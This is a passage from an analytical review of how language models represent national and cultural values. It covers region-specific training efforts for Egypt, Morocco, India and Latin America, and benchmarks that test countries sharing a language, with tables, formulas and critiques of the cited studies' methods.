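The rater term accounts for some people being stricter than others, and the item term accounts for some content being worse. In six of the eight datasets, adding the zone improved predictions significantly, even after accounting for the other characteristics. The improvement was modest, with unexplained variation between raters falling by about 4.6% on average across all eight.

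Cultural zone had one of its smallest effects in CREHate. Zone alone did not significantly improve predictions, and adding it to the demographic characteristics reduced the variation between raters by only 1.1%. That may be partly because the United States, Britain and Australia are all in the English-speaking zone, so grouping raters by zone can't detect differences between them. Cultural zones are too broad to replace countries when measuring differences between countries that share a language.

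Small average effects can still matter for particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four quadrants and looked for items that most people in exactly one quadrant would consider unsafe. For each quadrant q, they calculated

S_q = H_q × Π(1 − H_k), with k running over the other quadrants

H_q is the estimated probability that a majority in quadrant q would find the item unsafe. An item counted as culturally sensitive if S_q was above 0.5. For instance, all five raters in one quadrant objected to a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church, while none of the eight in another did. Those votes give H values of 0.98 and 0.002, and S is 0.98.

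About 10% of the items in most datasets were culturally sensitive by this rule, including 11.1% in CREHate. With a threshold of 0.7, the overall share fell to about 3%. Some of these items probably qualify by chance, because the rule accepts quadrants with as few as three raters. If 30% of people everywhere considered an item unsafe, two panels of three would meet the 0.5 threshold about 17% of the time. Most of the datasets have many more raters per item, so chance results are less likely, but 10% is better read as a rough estimate than as the share of unsafe content that a single-country panel would miss.

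### Do national values serve users better?

One could argue from these results that models should match each country's values. The argument has three premises: values differ by country, local answers serve users better, and the national distribution of opinion is the right local answer.

National averages clearly differ, as the surveys show. But a person's country can still be a poor guide to that person's values. For a yes–no question in two countries with equal numbers of people, the share of all variation that lies between the countries is

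share = ((p₁ − p₂) / 2)² / (p̄(1 − p̄))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the countries' percentages as fractions, and p̄ is their average. When asked which qualities children should learn, 57% of Mexicans and 41% of Spaniards named obedience, so country accounts for 2.6% of the variation in answers. For Egypt and Morocco (56% and 36%), it accounts for 4%. Even for Nigeria and the United Kingdom, which are 46 points apart, it accounts for 23%.

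Researchers have long disagreed about how much weight to give to such figures. According to Wightman, Bied and De Bie's *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), Fischer and Schwartz argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues argued in 2021 that nations are powerful cultural units, with a stronger effect than demographic differences or religions that cross borders. Both positions can be partly right, because national averages can differ widely even when differences between countries account for only a small share of the variation between individuals.

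Wightman and colleagues studied whether country or social background better predicts how closely a person agrees with language models. They compared the answers of ten models with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries in the European Social Survey. To score each person against each model, they divided the distance between the two answers to each question by the number of options, then averaged the results over 45 questions.

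Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in these scores, depending on the model. Fifteen characteristics, such as education, income and religion, together explained no more than country did. Country and these characteristics combined explained between 27.8% and 42.8%. When the researchers reweighted the samples to give every country a similar social make-up, the differences between countries hardly shrank.

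These percentages describe people's agreement with models, not their values. Two people who disagree about everything can have the same agreement score if the model's answers are halfway between theirs. The result also depends on what counts as a value. On 21 questions about abstract personal values, country explained much less of people's agreement with most models, both in absolute terms and relative to social background. Country seems to matter more for opinions on public issues than for what people say they care about in general. Neither country nor social background can substitute for the other on either kind of question.

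The case that local answers serve users better is strong for emergency numbers and much weaker for values. In the writing experiment, Indians changed a suggestion in 63.5% of tasks and Americans in 59.4%. Agarwal and colleagues call this difference significant, but when they repeatedly resampled the tasks, each figure varied by four to five points, so the difference could easily be chance. The experiment is evidence that an American default changes Indian writing. But because no group received suggestions adapted to India, it doesn't show that Indians would have preferred an Indian default or benefited more from it.

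What a person wants also depends on the task. An Indian writing to a boss in Delhi probably wants an email that sounds normal there. A teenager in Cairo who asks how to talk to strict parents needs a reply that takes Egyptian families into account, but may not want the average Egyptian parent's opinion.

### What a national distribution leaves out

Even if users want local answers, a model need not reproduce the national distribution. Suppose a model recommends obedience to 57% of its Mexican users, chosen at random, and not to the other 43%. It would match the distribution exactly, but would agree with only 0.57² + 0.43² = 51% of users on average. Always giving the majority answer would raise this to 57%, so it is the better policy if the aim is to agree with as many users as possible.

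The best argument for having a model reproduce a country's disagreements is that giving millions of people the majority view could make the country's opinions more uniform over time. In the writing experiment, suggestions made texts more alike within each country as well as between the two. Varying the answers at random is an odd remedy, though, because a user who gets the minority view may have no use for it. A reply that explains both positions would preserve the disagreement without leaving each user's advice to chance.

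A country's average can also hide how far its people agree. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, measured this with cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology that estimates a group's shared answers from the correlations between its members. They used World Values Survey data from ten countries, including Mexico, Colombia and Peru. In each country, they correlated every pair of respondents' answers and calculated

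consensus strength = λ₁ / Σ λᵣ

The λs are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations, and λ₁ is the largest. The result is close to 1 if one common pattern explains nearly all the answers, and lower if the answers follow many different patterns. The researchers then repeated the calculation with 60 sets of model answers for each country, from ten models and six prompts.

On religious values in the five more ethnically mixed countries, the models' consensus answers matched people's on every question, but their consensus strength was 0.17 higher, so they gave the typical answer and overstated how widely people share it. On science and technology, the models' consensus strength was 0.20 higher than the respondents', even though only 36% of the consensus answers matched. On happiness and well-being, there was less consensus among the models than among people.

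The study's design causes some of the inflated consensus. Five of the ten models belong to the same family, and a model answering six times as a typical Peruvian isn't meant to represent all Peruvians. Asking for the share of people who would choose each option, as Daryani and colleagues did, would be a fairer test of how well a model can estimate disagreement within a country. The comparison between mixed and more homogeneous societies is also inconclusive. After correction for multiple tests, consensus strength differed significantly only for happiness, and the match between consensus answers didn't differ significantly on any topic.

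People don't always regard the nation as the most important part of their culture. For *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026) asked 5,629 people in 13 countries to choose the three identities that mattered most to their culture. Religion or tradition came first with 48%, followed by family with 39% and nationality with 36%. In Nigeria, 70% chose ethnicity or tribe and 27% chose nationality, so a single Nigerian average would combine groups that many of these respondents consider more central to their culture than the nation. All the Nigerian respondents were under 35, and older Nigerians may answer differently.

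### Predicting, adapting and endorsing

Whether a national average is the right target depends on whether the model is predicting what a population thinks, adapting its help to one user, or endorsing a view in its own reply.

When a model is asked to predict a country's views, the national distribution is the correct standard. If someone asks what Jordanians think about having a neighbour with AIDS, an accurate reply is that 88% would object, regardless of how the model would advise a Jordanian to treat that neighbour. An accurate prediction also accounts for minorities, since turning 57% into "Mexicans believe" misreports the other 43%. Predictions can also stereotype a country by exaggerating how much its people agree, as many of the models in Pothugunta and Lalor's study did.

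Developers also need accuracy when they use models in place of human raters. Saakyan and colleagues had four models predict whether each quadrant of the cultural map would consider an item unsafe. Only one of the three test datasets covered all four quadrants, and on that dataset the models did not reliably beat a rule that always answered "unsafe". Models trained to find items that divide the quadrants did somewhat better, so developers could use them to choose which items to send to human raters from several cultures.

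When a model adapts to a user, stereotyping is a problem even if the model predicts national averages perfectly. With equal numbers of Mexican and Spanish users, guesses about each person's view on obedience can be right 51% of the time without knowing the country and 58% of the time with it. A model that treats every Mexican as a supporter of obedience will be wrong about 43% of them, and those users may reasonably object to being told what "their culture" believes. A sentence from the user about how their family does things is likely to be far more informative than their country.

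The risk is greater for migrants and minorities. A Moroccan in Madrid who writes in Spanish could get an answer based on Spain, on Morocco or on neither. If she holds mostly Moroccan views, her language and location together would suggest the wrong country. When Saakyan and colleagues assigned raters to zones, they had to choose between country of birth, residence and nationality, and they preferred country of birth or longest residence to current residence. A chatbot usually has even less information about its users than they had about their raters.

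The experiments on shared languages help little with such cases because they exclude most migrants by design. Lee and colleagues recruited people who had spent most of their lives in the country they represented. Agarwal and colleagues kept only those who had never lived anywhere else, and Bazaid and Zubiaga required the same country of birth, nationality and residence. This makes the national comparisons cleaner, but a model developed from these samples could serve settled majorities better without helping anyone else.

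Some of these groups already agree less with models. In Wightman and colleagues' data, Muslims scored 0.035 below the European average, and people who didn't feel part of their country's ethnic majority scored 0.01 below it. People with more education and income scored higher. The gap between the highest-scoring country, Sweden, and the lowest, Bulgaria, was 0.09. Moving a model towards each national average could reduce that gap while leaving the differences within each country.

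A further objection to a model endorsing a majority's view is that the majority can support denying rights to other people. In CREHate, 11 of 15 raters in one cultural quadrant labelled a post praising Uganda for fighting "violent homosexuality" as hateful, but only one of five in another quadrant did. A model that followed the second group's judgement would leave the post up, and gay users there would bear the consequences. Views on rights may also explain part of the gap in scores between European countries. Wightman and colleagues' questions included several on gay rights and gender equality, which most models either refused to answer or answered in favour of equal rights. A lower score in a more conservative country is therefore not necessarily a fault to correct.

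However, rejecting the national majority doesn't make the developer's own view neutral. GPT-5.6 Terra's treatment of comments giving religious advice on modesty shows the difficulty. The Arabic speakers who labelled these comments often didn't consider them sexist, but others might see them as pressure on women to cover themselves. A developer that overrides local judgement needs a reason that would also apply in its own country, such as a clear harm to someone's rights, and it isn't enough that a view is unusual in the United States.

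A model that keeps the three tasks separate doesn't have to choose between agreeing with the majority and ignoring it. It can accurately tell a Jordanian user that most Jordanians would object to a neighbour with AIDS, help the user talk with relatives who hold that view, and still explain that HIV does not spread through everyday contact.

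## What region-specific training data has achieved

Developers who want a model to distinguish Egyptian values from Moroccan ones can continue its pretraining on more text from each country, tune it on people's survey answers or preferences, or supply information about the country with the question, without retraining the model. Researchers have tried all three, and most report better scores for the countries they targeted, but few check whether the model also distinguishes between countries that share a language.

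### More text for Egypt and Morocco

In *NileChat*, El Mekki, Atou and colleagues (2025) made separate training data for Egypt and Morocco. Both countries' dialects have many speakers but little training text, so the researchers used a larger model, Command R+, to produce most of the data. To supply general knowledge, the model translated 5.5 million English educational texts into the dialects.

For local content, each prompt combined a persona, a local news or Wikipedia article, and local expressions such as proverbs or television dialogue. The researchers created the personas by turning Egyptian and Moroccan answers to the World Values Survey into 1,200 short descriptions of people with particular values. Command R+ then wrote stories, essays, blog posts, reviews and conversations from the prompts, about 1.5 million for Egypt and 750,000 for Morocco. The researchers also searched the web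 for thousands of local foods, festivals, landmarks and other concepts, and kept about 110,000 articles for Egypt and 30,000 for Morocco.

They mixed all this with existing Arabic, English and French text, for a total of 98.6 billion words, and used it to continue pretraining Qwen2.5 3B, a small general model. They then tuned one copy for each country and averaged the two copies' parameters. The result, NileChat, is a single model that has to infer the country from the question's dialect or another cue.

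The table shows scores on Palm, a test of local knowledge in which another model rates each answer from 0 to 10.

| Model | Egypt | Morocco |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B (instruction-tuned) | 2.86 | 2.31 |
| NileChat 3B | 5.72 | 5.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.61 | 5.42 |
| Atlas-Chat 9B | 5.24 | 4.84 |
| ALLaM 7B | 6.78 | 6.14 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.76 | 7.09 |

NileChat scored at least twice as high as Qwen2.5 3B for both Egypt and Morocco. It also beat Atlas-Chat 9B, a model three times its size that was tuned for the Moroccan dialect, so fluency in a dialect evidently doesn't guarantee local knowledge. But Gemma 3 4B, which has no special training for Egypt, did much better than NileChat on Egyptian questions. The model that rated the answers was also a Gemma 3 model, so its ratings may be biased towards Gemma 3 4B.

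A model's score on values was the share of survey respondents who had chosen the same answer as the model. NileChat scored higher than Qwen2.5 3B on 11 of 13 topics for both Morocco and Egypt. The exceptions were religious values for Morocco, political interest and participation for Egypt, and an index of postmaterialism for both. However, the personas in the training data came from the same survey as the test, so this is weaker evidence than a result on an independent survey.

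The score also barely penalises a model for treating the two countries alike. In the survey, 56% of Egyptians and 36% of Moroccans named obedience as an important quality in children. A model that leaves obedience out for both countries scores 0.44 for Egypt and 0.64 for Morocco, an average of 0.54. A model that gives each country's majority answer, including obedience only for Egypt, scores 0.56 and 0.64, an average of 0.60, which is only 0.06 higher. NileChat's scores show that it matches each country more closely, but they don't measure how far its answers for Egypt differ from those for Morocco.

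### Indian models that did no better

Results for India are less encouraging. *Fluent but Culturally Distant* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared five models built for Indian users (Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra) with five global ones, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. On the Inglehart–Welzel map, the United States was closer to India than any Indian model was. Telling the models to answer as an average Indian moved the global models an average of 15% closer to India, and the Indian models only 3%.

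The researchers also selected 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans clearly disagree, and calculated

lean = similarity(model, India) − similarity(model, United States)

All four global models that could be tested this way leaned towards American opinion, as did two of the five Indian models, Krutrim-2 and Nanda. The other three were roughly neutral. Dividing each question's lean by the distance between Indian and American opinion made every model appear to lean strongly towards the United States, by at least 0.47 on a scale that ends at 1.

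That adjusted figure is hard to reconcile with the neutral results. The distances in this set range from 0.4 to 1, so leans that average zero before being divided by distance cannot average below −0.43 afterwards. The unadjusted results are safer to rely on, and no Indian model leaned towards India in them.

Three of the Indian models could be compared with the global models they were built from. On 46 questions about Indian customs, Gajendra scored 45% and Airavata 52%, while their starting model, Llama 2 7B, scored 57%. Aryabhatta scored 52%, and its starting model, Gemma 7B, scored 50%. So regional tuning added almost no knowledge of India to these models and may have made some existing knowledge harder to recall.

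### Why the results differ

The two studies use different standards. El Mekki and colleagues tested whether a model had improved on a weak starting point, while Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a model was closer to Indian values than Americans are. NileChat could improve on 11 of 13 topics and still fail a test like the one Agarwal and colleagues used. NileChat also answered in the local dialects, whereas the Indian study used mostly English questions or instructions.

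These differences can't explain why local knowledge rose so much in NileChat and hardly at all in the Indian models, since both studies measured the change against a starting model. The content of the training data is a more likely reason. Agarwal and colleagues found that Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra relied on instruction data that software had translated from English into Hindi or other Indian languages, with little original Indian text. One source was a set of 6,000 Hindi how-to articles. NileChat also used translated text, but added over two million texts about local subjects during both pretraining and later tuning.

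Krutrim-2 leaned towards American opinion even though an Indian company seems to have pretrained it from scratch. More pretraining in a country may therefore not be enough to make a model reflect that country's values. The content of the training text probably matters more than the company's location.

### Latam-GPT

The largest regional effort in Spanish is Latam-GPT. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence launched it on 10 February 2026 to counter a bias towards the United States, according to AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026). IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (2026) reports that more than 60 organisations supported the project. LatamGPT has released a model called Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The name indicates that the developers started from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and tuned it on example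 answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT).

Latam-GPT's sources include court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia, according to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*. Such documents have an obvious country of origin, which most web pages lack. They should help the model learn facts about each country and its institutions, but a library record contains little about how Peruvians raise children. Textbooks and court decisions express values, but those of officials and judges rather than of the population.

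### Tuning on survey answers

Each survey answer has a country label and expresses a clear value, and training on survey answers takes far less computing than pretraining. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (September 2026), Czolgowski and Iyasele tested how well this works on one survey question, which asks people to rate the importance of God in their lives from 1 to 10. They had models answer as 63 kinds of people, defined by country (the United States, Slovakia or China), sex, age and education.

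For Bielik, a Polish model, the five worst-matched groups were all American. The researchers trained an adapter, a small add-on to the model, on 1,180 examples of these groups' most common answers to other questions, none about religion. The average Wasserstein distance for the five groups fell from 0.342 to 0.284. The distance for Slovak groups fell by 10% without any Slovak training data, but the distance for Chinese groups rose by 50%.

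The adapter raised the answers for nearly everyone, even though every prompt named the country. Americans rate the importance of God at 6.7 on average, Slovaks at 6.4 and Chinese respondents at 2.8, so higher answers improved the scores for the first two countries and worsened China's. If tuning on Egyptian answers moved a model's answers for Jordan by the same amount, scores for both countries could improve while the difference between the model's answers for them stayed the same.

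The method failed on Qwen3 4B. The five groups that the model matched worst were all Chinese, and after training on Chinese answers, it matched four of them even less well. The researchers suggest that the model may be too small or that its earlier preference tuning may have made it harder to change. The study covered only one question and three countries that don't share a language, so it is mainly useful as a warning to also test how well a model matches countries that developers didn't target.

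### Preferences built from surveys

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) turned survey answers into preference-tuning data. They selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in the combined World Values Survey and European Values Study, matched to the population by sex, age and education. They kept 41 groups of questions about how people should live and left out those about facts or personal habits. For each person and group of questions, a language model wrote realistic requests for advice, each with one reply the person would probably prefer and one they would probably reject. The released data contain about 500,000 examples, all in English.

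To test the data, the researchers trained a separate adapter for each of five countries (India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe) on top of Llama 3.1 8B. They then gave the model 900 dilemmas and compared its replies with each country's scores in GLOBE, a study of managers' values on nine dimensions. Average error fell by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. People in India and Japan also judged the tuned model's replies more typical of their country than the original model's about 70% of the time. People in Brazil did so 58% of the time, which could be chance. For these judgments, the researchers had selected the dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker in ordinary use.

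The five adapters remained very similar, however. The countries' GLOBE profiles differed by 0.494 points on average, but the adapted models' profiles differed by only 0.089, or 18% as much. Training the model directly on the preferred replies instead raised this to 23%, and a second pass through the data raised it to 30%. The data evidently contain more information about national differences than preference tuning retained.

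This also changes how to read the gains for individual countries. For India, the average error fell by 0.361, from 1.304 to 0.943. The error here is an average of absolute differences, so replacing India's adapter with another country's cannot raise it by more than the distance between the two adapted models. If that distance is the average of 0.089, the other country's adapter would still provide at least

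(0.361 − 0.089) / 0.361 = 75%

of India's gain. Most of the improvement was therefore probably a shift away from the original model's answers that suited all five countries, and not something specific to India.

PLURAL includes countries that share a language: Brazil and Portugal, and the United States, Canada and New Zealand. It includes only one Spanish-speaking country, Venezuela, and no Arab countries. Of these six countries, the researchers used only Brazil for training and testing, so the results don't show whether the data can separate Brazil from Portugal.

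### Preferences collected from people

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, which contains the choices of real people. In the usual way of collecting preferences, a model may offer four replies to a question about a disobedient child that all recommend reasoning with the child, so a rater who favours strictness has no way to express it. To avoid this problem, the researchers deliberately generated candidate replies that differed from one another.

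Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts. Developers can therefore see whether people in two countries disagree about the same replies, which they couldn't do with separate sets of prompts. But the data cover only five countries, according to Agarwal and colleagues, which limits comparisons among several countries that share a language.

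People's choices between replies worked less well than PLURAL as training data for national values. Llama 3.1 8B, when trained on these choices, improved moderately for India but not for Brazil, even though it had more training examples than PLURAL supplied for either country. One explanation is that people choose between replies for many reasons, such as length, tone and accuracy, and only some of their choices reflect values.

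### Better alignment with less variety

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, tuned six models on World Values Survey answers and measured what happened to the differences between people. The models answered as individual respondents from 14 countries. The researchers defined

alignment = average similarity(model's answer for a person, that person's answer)

diversity = average [1 − similarity(model's answer for person i, model's answer for person j)], with i and j from different countries

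The table gives diversity on a scale from 0 to 100, and how often the models chose the most common human answer, before and after tuning on all 14 countries.

| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | Majority answer before | Majority answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 41% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 41% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 42% | 57% |
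| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 41% | 56% |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 39% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 40% | 55% |
| Survey respondents | 37.9 | | 50% | |

Tuning improved alignment in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but also reduced diversity in all of them. On a question about trust in people of another nationality, nearly all the tuned models chose "do not trust very much" for every respondent, while 54% of the respondents chose "trust somewhat". A model that gives the same middling answer for everyone can still get a good average score, as the imaginary Model C does in the worked example on measurement.

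Part of the lost diversity is disagreement within countries, because the human figure of 37.9 compares individuals, not national averages. A model that gave every Jordanian one answer and every Uruguayan another would score lower than the respondents without confusing the two countries. But the loss of disagreement within countries can't explain the most extreme case. When the researchers left American and Australian respondents out of the training data, Gemma 2's diversity fell to 0.5, so it gave almost the same answers for all 14 countries. These include countries that share Arabic (Morocco, Tunisia and Jordan), Spanish (Bolivia and Uruguay) and English (Nigeria, the United States, Australia and New Zealand), though the study reports no separate results for these groups.

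The small training samples may have contributed. The researchers trained on 20 people per country and chose them to give varied answers, which makes national differences harder to see. Suppose they had drawn 20 Mexicans and 20 Spaniards at random. In the survey, 57% of Mexicans and 41% of Spaniards named obedience, but the standard error of the difference between samples this small is

√(0.57 × 0.43 / 20 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 20) = 0.156

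This is about as large as the difference, so the samples would tie or put the countries in the wrong order about 20% of the time. With 100 people per country, as in PLURAL, that would happen about 1% of the time. Even then, knowing the country does little to predict one person's answer, so training on individual answers only weakly pushes a model to separate Mexico from Spain. Training it to state the percentage for each country would make the difference part of the correct answer.

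### Information supplied with the question

Developers can also put information about the country into the prompt without changing the model. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by giving Llama 3.1 8B the target country's scores on the nine GLOBE dimensions, the same scores they used to grade the replies. The results were inconsistent across the five countries and often no better than with no information. A small model apparently can't infer from a score of 5 for "future orientation" what to say to someone choosing between saving and spending.

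One test in the Indian study described a social situation, such as a dinner guest eating with her left hand, and asked whether the behaviour was acceptable. When the prompt named only the country, most Indian models did slightly better than guessing on Indian situations, with an average accuracy of 39%. In the easiest version, the prompt stated the relevant rule, in this case to avoid eating with the left hand. This version tested reading comprehension rather than cultural knowledge, but two of the Indian models, Airavata and Gajendra, still did poorly. Even with the rule stated, all ten models still did better on American situations, which suggests that the Indian questions were also harder in ways unrelated to knowledge.

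Supplying the survey table is probably the best of these remedies when a user asks a model to predict opinion. A model given the number of Egyptians and Moroccans who named obedience only has to repeat the figures. Supplying a table is much less useful when a parent asks for advice, because no table contains the answer, or when no survey has covered the question.

### Proposals for Arabic and Spanish

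Keleg (2025), in *LLM Alignment for the Arabs*, argues that developers of Arabic models too often assume a single Arab culture. One question set, built from the CIDAR training collection, includes a question about what men should wear to a family gathering, with a jellabiya and ghutra (a robe and headscarf) as the correct answer. That suits some Gulf countries but is wrong for others. ACVA, a test that developers have used to evaluate Arabic models, contains over 8,000 statements written by a GPT model. It marks as false the statement that men and women can sit together in cafés in Arab culture. A developer who tuned a model to do well on ACVA would be teaching it a rule that many Egyptians and Moroccans don't follow.

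Keleg accepts that Arab countries share many values, and recommends four steps:

- Build research teams with members from different parts of the Arab world.
- Find out which topics people in each region want to discuss with a model, without assuming, for example, that everyone wants its views on religion.
- Learn when people prefer Standard Arabic, their own dialect, English or French.
- Collect more inclusive examples and preferences for tuning.

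The last step most directly supplies the missing information. In Arabic, ALLaM's answers lost less of the variety between countries than Llama's did, but they still lost some, so the other steps remain necessary even with training on Arabic as a whole.

In *The Case of Spanish as a Pluricentric Language*, Grandury and Galvan-Sosa (2025) use a distinction from linguistics between "correct" forms, which speakers accept in some situations, and "exemplary" forms, which a community regards as its standard. They treat each Spanish-speaking country as having its own exemplary forms. They plan to recruit contributors through existing communities, record each person's country, and use a model to generate candidate phrases and everyday dialogues. They would have linguists and social scientists design the annotation, and would check the chosen forms against text from each country. They want contributors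 with different levels of education because the earlier study they build on asked only 45 people, all with university degrees.

A review of eight existing datasets shows that they often omit the country each example came from. The Spanish part of Aya, a collection of instructions, has 4.5 million examples but no breakdown by country. #Somos600M, which teams created at a hackathon, has 2.3 million examples from nine countries and records the origin of each. The reviewers propose collecting data mainly on words, grammar and style. This would help a model sound Colombian, but the data could show what Colombians value only if contributors also answered questions about family, religion or authority.

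### What useful data must contain

The table compares these collections on four properties that the results suggest are necessary.

| Data | Country label | Value content | Countries that share a language | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NileChat | Yes | Survey-based personas | Egypt and Morocco | Mostly a model, using local material |
| Indian instruction data | India only | Little | None | Mostly translation from English |
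| PLURAL | Yes | Survey answers | Several for English, two for Portuguese | Models, using local answers |
| Community Alignment | Yes | Some | Few, with five countries in total | People's choices between a model's replies |
| #Somos600M | Yes | General instructions | Nine for Spanish | Hackathon teams |
| Aya (Spanish part) | No breakdown | General instructions | Unknown | Mostly existing datasets, reformatted or machine-translated |

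Without a country label, new text only shifts the average for the language. A dialect can serve as a label when people write in it, as in NileChat's data. Dialect is less reliable for Arabic newspapers, which mostly use the shared standard language. Developers should therefore record the country when they collect a text rather than guess it later.

The training text also needs to express local values. In the PLURAL study, 5,000 examples based on Indians' survey answers reduced the error for India by 18.1%, while the same number based on invented Indian personas reduced it by 7.0%. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite an experiment by Jinnai in which English training data that reflected Japanese moral norms worked better than Japanese data that reflected Western ones. Developers have mostly added text in local languages, which does not necessarily express local values.

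A model can match Egyptians' answers more closely by learning something true of most Arab countries. Teaching it how Egypt differs from Morocco requires answers to the same questions from both countries, in comparable Arabic, with enough respondents in each to show the difference reliably. None of the studies above tuned a model on such data from two countries that share a language and then measured whether the difference between its answers for them grew.

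Local authors matter because a survey records that someone values obedience, but not how they would explain that value to a teenager. When a model writes the explanation, it relies on its own assumptions. Checks on 50 PLURAL examples found that 98% were faithful to the survey answers, but the researchers also noticed Western names in a Malaysian scenario and a cannabis shop in Japan, where cannabis is illegal. El Mekki and colleagues acknowledge that their generated texts lack nuance, humour and implicit knowledge.

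Asking people to write all the text would be expensive, and volunteers rarely represent a whole country. Developers could use surveys to decide how often each view should appear and pay people who hold that view to write or correct the text.

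## What an adequate regional evaluation would contain

A test of whether a model can distinguish Egyptian values from Moroccan ones needs questions about both countries, asked in the same language. Many multilingual tests cover only one country per language, so they can't detect differences between countries that share a language.

### One country per language

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,500 test cases for ten countries, with one country per language. The United States represents English, France French, Spain Spanish and the United Arab Emirates Arabic. One part tests whether a model detects a detail that would cause offence locally, such as giving chrysanthemums as a thank-you present in France, where they signify death. Ten leading models detected such details in 69.5% of cases for the United States, 47.2% for Spain and 44.1% for the Emirates.

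A model could score 100% in Spanish by treating every Spanish speaker as a Spaniard. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't separate the effects of language and country, and they plan to compare Spain, Mexico and Argentina.

### Exam questions from 86 countries

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly from school, university, professional and licensing exams in 86 countries. The questions cover 91 languages and 127 combinations of language and country. Ten languages have questions from several countries, including 20 countries for Spanish, eight for Arabic, and two each for French and Portuguese. English isn't among the 91 languages, so the test can't be used to compare Nigeria with Australia.

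GPT-5.5 sorted the questions into four kinds, and its labels matched those of human annotators for about 80% of a sample of 100. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each kind, averaged over all languages and four commercial models (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7).

| Kind of question | Meaning | Original language | English translation |
|---|---|---|---|
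| Region-agnostic | Same answer everywhere, as in mathematics | 77.2 | 75.2 |
| Region-conditional | Answer depends on the country, as with the voting age | 73.7 | 68.4 |
| Region-anchored | Widely documented fact about one place, such as a major war | 83.8 | 81.7 |
| Region-embedded | Fact about one place found mainly in local sources, such as a folk custom | 69.3 | 60.8 |

The models did worst on region-embedded questions, partly because the category is defined as facts that are hard to find in English reference works. Translating these questions into English lowered accuracy by 8.5 points, compared with two points for region-agnostic questions. Models may recall local facts more easily in the local language, or GPT-5.5's translations may have lost some of the meaning. The best open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, correctly answered 66.5% of region-conditional and 57.0% of region-embedded questions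 in the original language.

Region-conditional questions matter most for shared languages, because the same Spanish question about a speed limit can have a different answer in each country. But every prompt identified the country, so the 73.7% figure measures what models know about a named country rather than which country they assume when none is named, as LocQA does. Removing the country's name from the prompts would reveal a wrong assumption only on questions whose four options included another country's answer.

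Romanou and colleagues warn against comparing accuracy between countries. Spain's 4,327 questions and Uruguay's 263 come from different exams, so a lower score for Uruguay could simply mean that its exams were harder. Their analysis of countries that share a language instead compares how much the original language helps:

residual = (accuracy in original language − accuracy in English) − average of this difference across the language's countries

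Both accuracies come from the same questions, which cancels much of the effect of question difficulty. Averaged over 22 models, the residual in Arabic was +1.3 points for Egypt and +0.8 for Jordan, but −1.4 for Morocco and −2.3 for the Emirates. In Spanish it ranged from +2.2 for Costa Rica to −4.6 for Panama, which had only 40 eligible questions. Mexico, Argentina and Spain were close to the Spanish average, and Brazil and Portugal did not differ clearly from each other. Of the 26 residuals, 11 had 95% intervals that excluded zero, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

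Arabic helps models more with Egyptian questions than with Emirati ones, and a single score for Arabic hides this. But the residual is not evidence that models favour Egypt, because a model could answer more Emirati than Egyptian questions correctly in both languages and still have a negative residual for the Emirates.

Romanou and colleagues also counted the questions that the models as a group answered no better than by guessing, in either language. These made up 13.6% of the region-anchored and region-embedded questions overall, 19.5% of Egypt's and 37.5% of Qatar's. On most of these Qatari questions, the models did significantly worse than guessing. If they simply didn't know the answers, they would score near 25%. Either the models share a wrong belief, perhaps a neighbouring country's answer, or the answer key is wrong.

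All these questions test knowledge, not values. Some concern religious or political positions, but each has only one accepted answer. A Jordanian exam could show what the authorities want pupils to write about obedience, but not that 47% of Jordanians consider it especially important for children.

### Value statements without survey answers

In *CIVICS*, Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024) collected 699 statements about values in five languages and from nine national settings. The sources include governments, political parties, campaign groups and news agencies. The table shows how many statements come from each country that shares English or French with another.

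| Country and language | Immigration | Disability rights | LGBTQI rights | Social welfare | Surrogacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (English) | 0 | 36 | 0 | 41 | 0 |
| Canada (English) | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 13 |
| Singapore (English) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| United Kingdom (English) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Canada (French) | 0 | 0 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| France (French) | 38 | 23 | 47 | 20 | 0 |

Australia and the United Kingdom have no topic in common. France and Canada share the topic of LGBTQI rights, but their statements differ, so a model that agreed with more of the Canadian ones might be responding to their wording. Nobody asked people in these countries whether they agreed with the statements, so there is no national distribution to compare a model's answers with.

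The collection is still useful for finding hidden assumptions about which country is meant. One statement is that a surrogate will be the child's legal parent at birth. Command R called it true, giving the United Kingdom as a typical example, while Mistral 7B replied that it was not true everywhere. Neither reply is unreasonable, because the statement doesn't name a country.

### Choosing countries and questions

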